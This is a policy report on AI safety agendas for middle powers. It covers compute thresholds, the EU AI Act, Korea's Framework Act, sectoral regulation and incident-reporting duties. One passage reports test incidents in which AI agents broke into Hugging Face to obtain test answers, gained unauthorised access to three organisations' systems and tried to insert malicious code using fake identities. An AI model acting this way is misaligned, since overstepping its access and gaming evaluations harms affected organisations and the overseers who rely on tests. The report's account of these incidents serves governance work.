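# Choosing a national AI safety policy agenda: what a country can do to gain a role in AI safety governance

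## Countries that govern AI models built elsewhere

A national AI safety policy agenda is the set of laws, institutions, budgets and diplomatic positions a government uses to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Most governments that write one have no company at home that builds the most capable AI models. Nearly all of the few such companies are in the United States or China, but people in every country use their models or suffer when somebody misuses them. Brazil, Japan, Kenya and Norway can each pass laws on AI, but none of them has such a company to inspect.

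### Frontier models and the companies that train them

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training, in which a company runs a very large amount of text, images or other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs become useful. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made such models a legal category. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier models as a subset of general-purpose ones, since a model may handle a wide range of tasks without being among the most capable.

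It is hard to define in a statute which models are "among the most capable", so some lawmakers have used training compute as a proxy, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶, so a model between the two thresholds falls under the extra EU duties but outside the Californian definition. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because a model that led the field when it crossed the threshold may be ordinary a few years later but will still be above it.

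In 2025 the United States produced 59 models that the research group Epoch AI lists as notable, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to South Korean government figures cited in *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and Brookings judges that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. The gap in spending is wider. Five US companies may put more than $700 billion into capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, whereas the EU hopes to raise about €30 billion in public and private money for its planned "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres. Few governments can close this gap by founding their own frontier developer, so nearly all of them have to base a safety agenda on models built elsewhere.

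### What training settles, and whom a government can reach

A developer makes the most important decisions about a model before anyone outside the company sees it. The developer chooses how much compute to use and which data to include or remove. It then does safety tuning, which is further training meant to make the model refuse certain requests. Finally, it decides which tests to run, whether to release the model, who may use it, and which filters to add.

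Schwab and colleagues stress that training establishes a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them. Because one model serves many purposes, nobody can see all of its capabilities by examining a single application. Their example is sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning, but a user can produce the images wherever the model is available. The government of that user's country can prosecute the user, order a platform to delete the images and penalise the local firm that sold the service, but it cannot remove the capability from the model.

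Suppose a bank in Nairobi builds a customer-service assistant on an American model rented over the internet. Kenya's central bank can tell the bank to test the assistant, keep records of its failures or switch it off, because it already licenses and supervises the bank. But the bank has never seen the training data and cannot retrain the model, and the American supplier may have no office, licence or assets in Kenya, so the central bank has few ways to put pressure on it. Schwab and colleagues write that states in this position can neither license nor tax the companies that supply the models, so they direct their rules at deployers (the organisations that put a system to use), purchasers, online platforms and supervised firms. Among the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped, the main exceptions are the EU and South Korea, which have placed binding duties on the providers of general-purpose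 models.

A developer's home government has much stronger means of controlling access to a model. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until Washington lifted the controls. The order came less than two weeks after Anthropic had announced wider access to Mythos for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). A foreign government can therefore lose access to a model that its hospitals use or its experts are still testing, without having any say in the decision.

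### AI middle powers and smaller states

In the following sections, an AI middle power is a country that has no frontier developer but has some influence through its market, region, industry or rules. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. According to Schwab and colleagues, the criteria in use include military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies and how a state describes itself. Writers on AI have narrowed the idea in different ways. The analyst Anton Leicht applies the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Chatham House, a London think tank, applies it to countries that cannot compete with those two but still aim to influence how AI is developed, deployed and governed.

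Schwab and colleagues define a middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. The definition used here follows theirs closely. A definition based on economic advancement would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, although both are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found. One based on ambition would be too broad, since almost any government with an AI strategy could meet it.

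Defining middle powers by their position relative to the AI frontier requires someone to decide where the frontier lies. Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and rely on outside estimates of compute. By that measure, France and Canada are middle powers, even though Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. One larger training run could move either country out of the category without changing its diplomatic weight. The position-based definition is still more useful for policy than one based on general national weight, because it groups countries by the problem they share. When Schwab and colleagues scored their jurisdictions on general national weight, from 8.15 for France to 3.42 for Kenya, the scores predicted very little about the rules each had written.

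No firm line separates middle powers from smaller states. Iceland, Latvia and Moldova signed a September 2026 call for control of frontier AI alongside Germany and Canada, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the signatories as "all, arguably" middle powers. That is generous, since a developer would lose little if Iceland closed its market, and a threat to do so would achieve little. Such a state still has votes in international organisations, experts it can lend to joint work, and in some cases a resource that others want.

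Kazakhstan, with about 21 million people, has critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres. It joined the US-led supply-chain group Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation three weeks later, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. It may not be able to stay active in both, since the US State Department has said that trusted partners in Pax Silica cannot also engage substantively in initiatives that advance a competing vision. Other small states work through regional groups. Members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, are coordinating their AI rules to gain autonomy, according to an Australian think tank cited in *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

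### Why governments took up the question in 2026

In July and August 2026 two frontier developers and a government testing body disclosed that AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own, using software tools) had acted against real systems during tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that its models, during a test of hacking skill with some safeguards switched off, had exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion, and OpenAI's investigation tied it to the test. OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the case, but at OpenAI's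 request and only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests advanced models, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project using fake identities. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so the agents had not escaped, and their most serious attempts failed. On 21 September twenty countries and the EU cited recent incidents when they called for international oversight of frontier AI. Neither the United States nor China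 took part, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

### A test of a meaningful role

Governments often say they want a meaningful role in AI governance but seldom say what would count as one. The following sections use this report's own test, under which an action counts if it changes at least one of three things: what a developer must do, what governments know about a model, or what other states adopt.

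A developer must do something new when a law, or a contract it wants to win, requires a step such as testing a model before release or notifying an authority after an accident. A pledge the company had already made voluntarily does not count, even if a minister announces it. Governments know more about a model when a public body obtains evidence they did not have before. AISI's tests count because they revealed behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that AISI had not anticipated. A ministry's summary of a developer's published safety report would not count. Other states adopt something when they copy a law, accept a test method or join an agreement that the country drafted or brokered. This does not count if they would have done the same without the country's involvement.

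That comparison with what would have happened anyway is difficult, and often nobody can make it with certainty, but it is still a better guide than counting documents. Schwab and colleagues warn that the number of instruments a country has issued is a poor measure of how far its governance reaches.

The test also leaves out much that a government should do, such as providing backup systems for hospitals and training police on cloned voices, because these measures protect citizens without giving the country any say over models. Not everyone accepts that a middle power can alter a developer's duties at all. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board.

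### The available actions

Winter-Levy and his co-authors find that governments and analysts want middle powers to build national models, pool resources to build frontier models, control a bottleneck in the AI supply chain, or adopt AI faster. Most of these are economic strategies, which belong in a safety agenda only where a country can use its industrial position to gain influence over developers or access to their models.

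Other lists are more directly about safety. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for projects from a funder with about $10 million to distribute, includes independent evaluation of models and neutral checking of international agreements among the roles open to these countries. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want them to require testing before release and independent audits for entry to their combined markets, and to share testing facilities and incident monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Chatham House's work on AI sovereignty adds the capacity to shape standards. These are advocates' arguments and do not show that the actions work.

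| Action | What it needs | Change it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines and laws | Legal drafters; a regulator with powers; for binding duties, a statute | What a developer must do; what other states adopt |
| Require incident reports and plan for emergencies | A legal duty or supervisory power; staff who can read the reports and act on them | What governments know |
| Fund a testing body and safety research | Steady money; technical specialists; access agreements with developers | What governments know |
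| Join shared testing | A few specialists; partner institutes | What governments know; what other states adopt |
| Take part in technical standards | Experts' time over several years; a seat through the national standards body | What other states adopt; what a developer must do, where a law or contract cites the standard |
| Set conditions in public purchasing | Procurement staff; contract clauses; often no new law | What a developer must do |
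| Set conditions on market access | Binding law; a large market, or partners who add theirs | What a developer must do |
| Use a place in the supply chain | An industry that developers depend on; legal control over its exports | What a developer must do |
| Negotiate declarations and treaties | Diplomats with technical advice; partner governments | What other states adopt |

Money is seldom the only obstacle. Actions that directly target a developer's duties require legal authority, buying power or an industry that is hard to replace, and a small state may not have enough of any of these on its own. Joint testing and standards work mainly require skilled people and willing partners, so a government with a handful of specialists can start there while it is still drafting a law.

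## Writing domestic guidelines and laws

A government that wants rules on AI can publish general guidance, let an existing regulator instruct the firms it supervises, or pass a law covering AI as a whole. Most governments have so far relied on guidance. The fullest evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who reviewed official texts from twenty jurisdictions and recorded what each provision requires and of whom.

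### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Peru and Kenya. They kept 101 "instruments", ranging from criminal statutes to national strategies. Each had to define general-purpose AI or a sub-class such as generative AI, or contain rules aimed at risks specific to such AI. The researchers left out most voluntary commitments by companies, as well as defence and national security, where governments often do not publish their rules.

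They then split each instrument into provisions, usually one per section, which gave 382 in total. They sorted these into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, setting prohibitions and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision they coded who carries the duty, how firmly it is worded and, where relevant to the area, the consequences of a breach. Where a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded a confirmed absence, to distinguish countries with no rule from countries nobody checked. The dataset has 205 such records. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, so one gap can evidently produce several records, and 205 is not a count of uncovered areas.

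Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU accounts for 26 and Brazil for 18, together more than half of the binding provisions. Schwab and colleagues count ten jurisdictions with no binding provision in force. These include France and Germany, whose binding rules come from the EU rather than their own parliaments. Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa have none at all. The tenth appears to be the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding text is the data protection law of a financial free zone in Dubai.

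Even binding rules seldom apply to the model's developer. Twelve of the United Kingdom's 44 provisions are binding, but all twelve are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Fifteen of the twenty binding instruments also do not define the class of AI they apply to, so a developer may have to guess whether a rule covers its model or only the products that other firms build on it.

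Of the 127 prohibitions in the dataset, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. A regulator can test a system for a forbidden capability before release, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no way to detect a breach, although absolute bans look the strictest. Most of the 27 are in criminal statutes or ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing.

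The study is a working paper, and Schwab and colleagues are still inviting comments. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus to find provisions and propose codes for 471 of the 587 records, 98 of them from translated text. A researcher checked each proposal against the original. A second researcher had to review only records flagged as low-confidence, and none were flagged at publication. Even so, the main result is fairly robust. Misclassifying ten provisions would change the binding share by less than three percentage points, and the pattern held when the researchers dropped twelve instruments that qualified only because they define a sub-class such as generative AI.

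Two other limits are more serious. The researchers coded legal texts but did not check whether anyone complies with them. They also built their four areas partly from the EU AI Act, so it is no surprise that the EU covers those areas best.

### General guidance

General guidance usually comes from a ministry or a technology agency. India's electronics and IT ministry issued its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. In July 2026, Taiwan's digital ministry published a framework under which sectoral authorities classify AI risks in fifteen domains. Parliament does not have to vote on such guidance, so the ministry can issue it on its own timetable and replace it when the technology changes.

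Guidance is not legally binding, and a company that ignores it normally faces no penalty. Of the 181 recommendations Schwab and colleagues found, 126 come from bodies with no enforcement powers. Canada's voluntary code is a typical case. A Canadian expert told the researchers that it carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

Guidance can still serve as a first draft of later law. Nearly half of the non-binding instruments in the mapping define general-purpose AI or something close to it, compared with a quarter of the binding ones. Legislators looking for wording to borrow will find most of it in guidelines and strategies.

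Japan is an exception to the rule that companies can ignore guidance. It has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security, which named no supplier, though everyone understood which one it meant. Companies feel pressure to comply because they may lose public contracts if they disregard a ministry. Another government could copy the wording of a Japanese guideline and get none of this effect, because it depends on what companies stand to lose.

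### Rules from a sectoral regulator

The same dependence explains why a sectoral regulator can often achieve more with a guidance note than a technology ministry can. A banking or health authority already has powers over the firms it regulates. It can decide that an existing duty, such as managing suppliers or protecting customers, also covers AI, then write to those firms and ask about compliance at the next inspection. The legal basis varies widely. Schwab and colleagues found that financial authorities relied on consumer protection in the UAE, money-laundering law in Israel and operational resilience (the duty to keep services running) in the UK.

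In February 2026 the Central Bank of the UAE issued a guidance note on AI for the financial institutions it licenses. It calls for suitably qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of a bank's AI suppliers every year. The note is soft law, but according to an expert reviewer it works like hard law in practice, because an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence.

Chile's national consumer agency had less obvious leverage. It recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and industry resisted at first. Chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert Schwab and colleagues interviewed. Companies may have complied partly because adding a line of text to a chatbot costs little. The expert thought that authorities with a well-defined field keep up with the technology better than a legislature does, but accepted that their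 rules have less democratic backing.

The evidence for all three cases is thin, consisting of the views of a few anonymous experts, and nobody has measured compliance. But the cases are consistent with one another, and the Canadian code fits the same pattern as a contrasting case, since its sponsors had no existing leverage over the developers they wanted as signatories.

The other advantage is speed, because a supervisor does not have to wait for a legislature. It can also act in a country with no general AI law. Britain has no such law, but the Bank of England, the UK's financial conduct regulator and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience in May 2026. Some sectoral rules are also formally binding. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs the country's courts, requires impact assessments of the AI that courts use and audits of those assessments.

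Of the 101 instruments, 25 govern a single sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Financial services has the most provisions (21), followed by digital services (17) and criminal law (12). Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no sectoral instrument on general-purpose AI, so many governments have not used powers that their regulators may already hold.

The main gap in the sectoral route is the model itself. Only 25 of the 97 sectoral provisions apply to AI providers. Four of those, three in Singapore and one in Britain, call for an evaluation of the general-purpose model, but no authority can enforce them. Every enforceable sectoral rule applies to a system already running inside a supervised organisation.

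A sectoral rule is also triggered by the same kinds of events as the law it grew out of. For example, a bank's customer-service assistant might give a user detailed help with making a toxin without any loss of money, leak of customer data or interruption to the service. The financial supervisor may then have no grounds to act, even though this failure is far more serious than the ones its rules describe. As in the Nairobi example, the supervisor also has no authority over the model's developer.

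A government can sometimes fix an existing rule without starting over. The Dubai International Financial Centre's 2023 data protection regulations placed conditions on certain commercial uses of AI, but the free zone had no system for certifying that firms met them. In 2026 its data protection commissioner added one, using the office's existing powers to accredit certifiers. Schwab and colleagues think several other jurisdictions have laws that are missing just one such part.

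### A statute covering AI as a whole

A general AI statute takes much longer. The European Commission adopted an AI strategy in 2018 and set up an expert group later that year, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The EU adopted the AI Act six years later, in 2024, and most provisions were to apply two years after that.

South Korea moved faster but still took several years. Its first comprehensive AI bill dates from 2021, and political uncertainty around the April 2024 elections delayed the work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The National Assembly passed the Framework Act, also called the AI Basic Act in English, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

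After parliament passed the Act, the science ministry still had to turn its general duties into numbers and procedures. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four layers of rules: the Act, an Enforcement Decree, notices and guidelines. The ministry had a draft decree in September 2025 and planned to finish by December, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The final decree is dated 22 January, the day the Act took effect, so companies had the definitive text only when the duties began. Korea is still ahead of the others on this step, since Schwab and colleagues found no other case of secondary legislation under a general AI statute among the twenty jurisdictions.

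The Assembly then began amending the Act before it took effect, passing an amendment on 31 December 2025, three weeks ahead of that date, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. New provisions on 21 July 2026 required public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and provided for support to people whom AI may leave behind, as Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports. Members filed nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some would tighten security rules for AI agents, while others would relax the duty to label AI-generated content. A government that chooses a statute should therefore budget for years of follow-up work by specialist staff.

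Switzerland has largely avoided writing its own guidelines and laws. Schwab and colleagues found only one Swiss instrument, and their expert reviewers attributed the low number to Switzerland's reliance on the reach of EU law.

### EU and Korean duties for the most capable models

The EU and Korea are the only jurisdictions in the mapping that bind model providers across the whole economy. They are also the only ones that use training compute to decide which models the stricter duties cover.

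| | EU AI Act | Korea's Framework Act and decree |
|---|---|---|
| Class of model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Large-scale (or "high-performance") AI |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | At least 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of the threshold | Creates a presumption, which the provider can rebut | One of three conditions, all of which must hold |
| Main duties | Assess systemic risks; test the model, including by adversarial testing; report serious incidents | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life; run a risk-management system; send the results to the science minister |
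| Supervisor | AI Office of the European Commission | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| On a breach | Orders to reduce risks, restrict the model or withdraw it; fines | Corrective order; a fine of up to 30 million won if the company ignores it |

In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A 2025 Code of Practice explains the EU duties in more detail and lists the risks a provider should consider, including loss of control over a model and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, so other providers have to meet the Act's duties in some other way.

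The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand information from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or take it off the market. It can also impose fines. No other middle power in the mapping has comparable powers over a foreign developer. Two months is too short to judge how the Office will use these powers. One analyst cited by Schwab and colleagues considers the Office under-resourced for its mandate and expects that providers may end up leading the work on the Code. Schwab and colleagues also present Anton Leicht's argument that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that middle powers should concentrate on how companies deploy AI. They reply that most middle powers already do.

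Korea's Act covers more than the largest models. Companies must tell users when a service runs on generative or "high-impact" AI, and must label generated content. High-impact AI means systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, in fields such as recruitment and lending. Providers of such systems must have plans for managing risks and explaining results, assign people to supervise the systems, and keep records for five years, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

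The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, however, reports that in January 2026 the government said no Korean service yet counted as high-impact, because it reads the term as fully automated decision-making. The government also believed that no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria for the large-scale class. By the test in the previous section, the large-scale clause therefore did not change what frontier developers had to do when it took effect. The article also repeats officials' description of the frontier duties as a world first, which is hard to reconcile with the EU Act of 2024.

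Sanctions are also light, with a maximum fine of about $20,300. For a foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, large enough to need a representative in Korea, that is 0.003 percent of revenue. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, in which it will investigate only in exceptional cases such as loss of life. According to ministry documents quoted in IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the grace period for fines is meant to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

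Other critics object to the law's design. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, recommended changing the compute-based safety duty and replacing mandatory labels with voluntary standards, on the grounds that labels are technically fragile and do not address the harms that worry policymakers.

The duty to appoint a representative may be the most useful part for other countries to study. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026), it applies to foreign companies with revenue above certain levels or more than a million daily users in Korea, including OpenAI and Google. The representative must have a Korean address and submit safety results to the ministry on the company's behalf. This addresses one of the problems the Kenyan central bank faced in the earlier example,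 where it had no local office to write to. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to check their compliance before they launch in Korea.

Schwab and colleagues say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate models, but later in the paper they say that Article 30 of Korea's AI law does. The official list of article titles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) suggests that the abstract is closer to correct. Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which sounds like help for companies that want certification. The obligation to ensure safety is in Article 32, and it concerns managing risks and reporting the results.

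### A model between the two thresholds

Suppose an American developer trains a model with a total of 5 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it in both Paris and Seoul. A data centre that sustained 10¹⁹ operations per second would need about 58 days to train it. Some English summaries of the Korean rule, including those from Stimson and ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, add "per second" to the threshold, which changes it from a measure of total training computation to a measure of the computer's speed.

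The model's training compute is five times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut this with evidence that the model is an exception. Unless the developer succeeds, it must assess the model's systemic risks, carry out adversarial tests and report serious incidents, and the AI Office can examine the model itself.

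In Korea, the same model is at half the threshold of 10²⁶. Article 32 requires a risk assessment only if a model meets that threshold, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. The developer would therefore not have to give the minister a risk assessment, even if the model were the most capable in the world. The developer would still have to label generated content and, if it were large enough, appoint a representative.

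If the developer doubled the training run to 10²⁶ operations, the model would meet the first Korean condition and the ministry would have to consider the rest. In Korea the stricter duties apply only if the model meets every condition, whereas in Europe the developer has to show why they should not apply.

The gap exists because Korea had the American threshold of 10²⁶ in mind when it set its own. A third country that copies one of these numbers is choosing which models its staff will have to deal with. The lower threshold covers more models and creates more paperwork, while the higher one may cover none, as in Korea at the start.

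Korea may still close part of the gap through one of the bills that 안 describes. The bill, filed on 3 August, would allow the state to designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current Act lacks an adequate safety regime for such models. The state could use this power on a dangerous model regardless of its training compute, but the ministry would need staff who can recognise one.

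### The bills in Brazil, Kenya, Chile and Nigeria

Four countries have drafted general laws that would place duties on AI providers. None of the drafts had passed by 30 July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset.

Brazil's Bill 2338 has been before the legislature since May 2023 and was still in committee. Meanwhile, Brazil has put binding rules into force through its criminal law, its electoral court and the council that governs its judges.

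Kenya's bill dates from February 2026 and was also in committee. It would create an AI commissioner's office with enforcement powers and have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Outside the EU and the UAE, the office would be the only AI-specific body in the mapping with such powers.

Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill of November 2025 would create duties to assess and evaluate AI, with accredited auditors, but it contains no prohibitions. The bill was in committee.

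Chile's bill is the least likely to pass. The government introduced it in May 2024 and later offered a substitute text modelled closely on the EU Act. Schwab and colleagues consulted two Chilean experts, one of whom said that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the substitute text at public hearings. Neither expected the bill to advance in its present form, and both noted that the administration in office since March 2026 has not supported it.

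Schwab and colleagues describe the bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria as ones that would combine binding duties on evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting. Their data support this only for Brazil. They record no reporting duty in Chile or Nigeria, and Kenya's only reporting provision is in its national strategy, not its bill.

### Do countries with less AI industry draft stricter rules?

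The four bills have encouraged the idea that countries with weaker industries seek stricter regulation. Kenya and Nigeria want mandatory duties, while Japan, Singapore and Canada, which have more to lose, prefer voluntary measures. Schwab and colleagues raise the idea but do not claim to have settled it. They note that three of the four countries behind the bills are in the lower half of their ranking of national weight, but their table shows all four there. Brazil, the highest of them, is twelfth of nineteen.

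That ranking is a poor measure of AI industry, however, because it also counts military spending, diplomatic standing and the quality of democracy. One of its six components, which covers minerals, computing infrastructure, notable AI models and semiconductors, is a better measure. The five lowest scorers on it are Peru (0.17 out of 10), Kenya (0.56), Nigeria (1.53), South Africa (1.84) and Chile (2.15). Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have drafted demanding bills. Peru has only a prohibition in its criminal law, and South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 and has nothing in the dataset.

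Taiwan (6.49), Japan (6.48) and Korea (6.05) score highest. Japan fits the claim well. Taiwan fits it less well, because it has two binding sectoral statutes but only soft law on general-purpose AI across the economy. Korea contradicts it, as the only country in the sample to have legislated, on its own initiative, binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. France and Germany also count against the claim, since both are subject to EU rules and score above 5.

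The claim holds up moderately well for drafts. It fails for binding duties on model providers that are already in force, because only the EU and Korea have them and both have a substantial AI industry. The sample is also small, and Schwab and colleagues chose it partly for regional spread and for the languages they could read. Sponsoring a strict bill may carry little political risk until the bill nears a vote and organised opposition appears, as it did in Chile. Another possible explanation is that a statute needs experienced regulators and drafters, whom richer states with larger technology sectors find easier to hire. Either could explain why one group of countries has ambitious drafts and another has enacted law. Repeating the mapping after the Kenyan and Brazilian votes would help to distinguish between these explanations.

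## Incident reporting and emergency plans

Most of the rules described so far apply before anything goes wrong. A government also has to find out when something does go wrong and know in advance who will respond. For a country without a frontier developer, incident reports are one of the few ways to learn what a developer already knows about its models. Yet Schwab and colleagues found no rule at all more often in this area than in the other three they mapped.

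### The four elements of a reporting duty

A reporting duty sets out who receives the report, what event triggers it, when it is due, and what happens if nobody makes it. Schwab and colleagues argue that a government cannot enforce the duty in practice if any of these four elements is missing. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has all four. A company that learns of a breach of personal data has 72 hours to tell a named supervisory authority, which can fine it for failing to do so.

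The law has to define what counts as an incident first, because a reporting deadline means little without that definition. Schwab and colleagues used the OECD's definition of a serious incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, has also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. A shared format makes reports from different countries easier to compare, but each government still has to decide who must report, by when, and what the penalty is for failing to do so.

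### What the twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of incident reporting, and recorded 78 confirmed absences. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have no reporting duty. France and Germany have only the duties that come from EU law, so ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Canada and the UAE could add a reporting duty fairly easily, since Canada already has a body that evaluates AI and the UAE has a financial supervisor that could receive reports.

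Where provisions exist, they are usually incomplete. Nineteen of the 27 include no consequence for failing to report. Only six set a deadline in hours or days, while most of the others use words such as "promptly" or leave the timing to later rules. Just three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report adverse events involving generative AI. That rule has one part of the state report to another, so it creates a record, but the government does not learn from it what developers know.

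Nine provisions concern companies that provide AI models or systems. Only three are binding and in force, all of them European. Outside the EU, no AI rule in the mapped countries legally obliges a developer to report a serious incident. Even South Korea's Framework Act has no reporting channel. The country's financial supervisor has voluntary guidelines that ask financial companies to report AI incidents immediately. When Schwab and colleagues were writing, Korea was consulting on a draft notice that might close part of the gap for operators of the largest models.

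Eight of the provisions use a reporting channel that a government had already built for something else, such as cyber attacks or financial crime. This saves money, but as with other sectoral rules, the existing trigger for filing a report may not fit an AI failure. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority changed the trigger by telling the firms that report to it to file when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. A regulator with a working channel can do the same in a guidance note.

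### The EU, Indian and British designs

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and can be fined if it does not. The article gives no number of days, so the AI Office would have to show in each case that the delay was undue. It could argue this about a delay of several weeks, so Schwab and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a company can never breach a duty with no stated period. A fixed deadline, such as 72 hours, would remove the need for that argument.

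Article 73 of the Act sets fixed reporting deadlines for high-risk AI systems, based on the severity of the harm. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice sets a staged reporting schedule for its signatories. A 2026 amendment lets a defined class of providers report directly to the AI Office instead of going through a member state first.

India has five reporting provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but none applies to model providers. Guidelines from CERT-In, the national cyber emergency team, require notice within six hours and list AI-assisted exploitation as a reportable event. India's AI Governance Guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents, to which people could report without the threat of a penalty. An advisory committee on finance recommended a similarly tolerant approach to encourage early disclosure. India is the only mapped jurisdiction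 that deliberately left out penalties.

The argument for this design is that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. That is a good reason to protect those who report, but a weaker reason to let companies stay silent. A government can promise not to use a report against the company that sent it and still fine companies that conceal incidents. The Indian database, which does not exist yet, is planned with the promise but not the fines.

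Britain plans to add AI to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. As introduced, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give operators of essential services and certain suppliers 24 hours from becoming aware of a significant incident to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and 72 hours to submit a fuller report (Hunton, *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament*, 2025). On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government would amend the Bill to deal with loss of control over AI. He said this would include reporting serious incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

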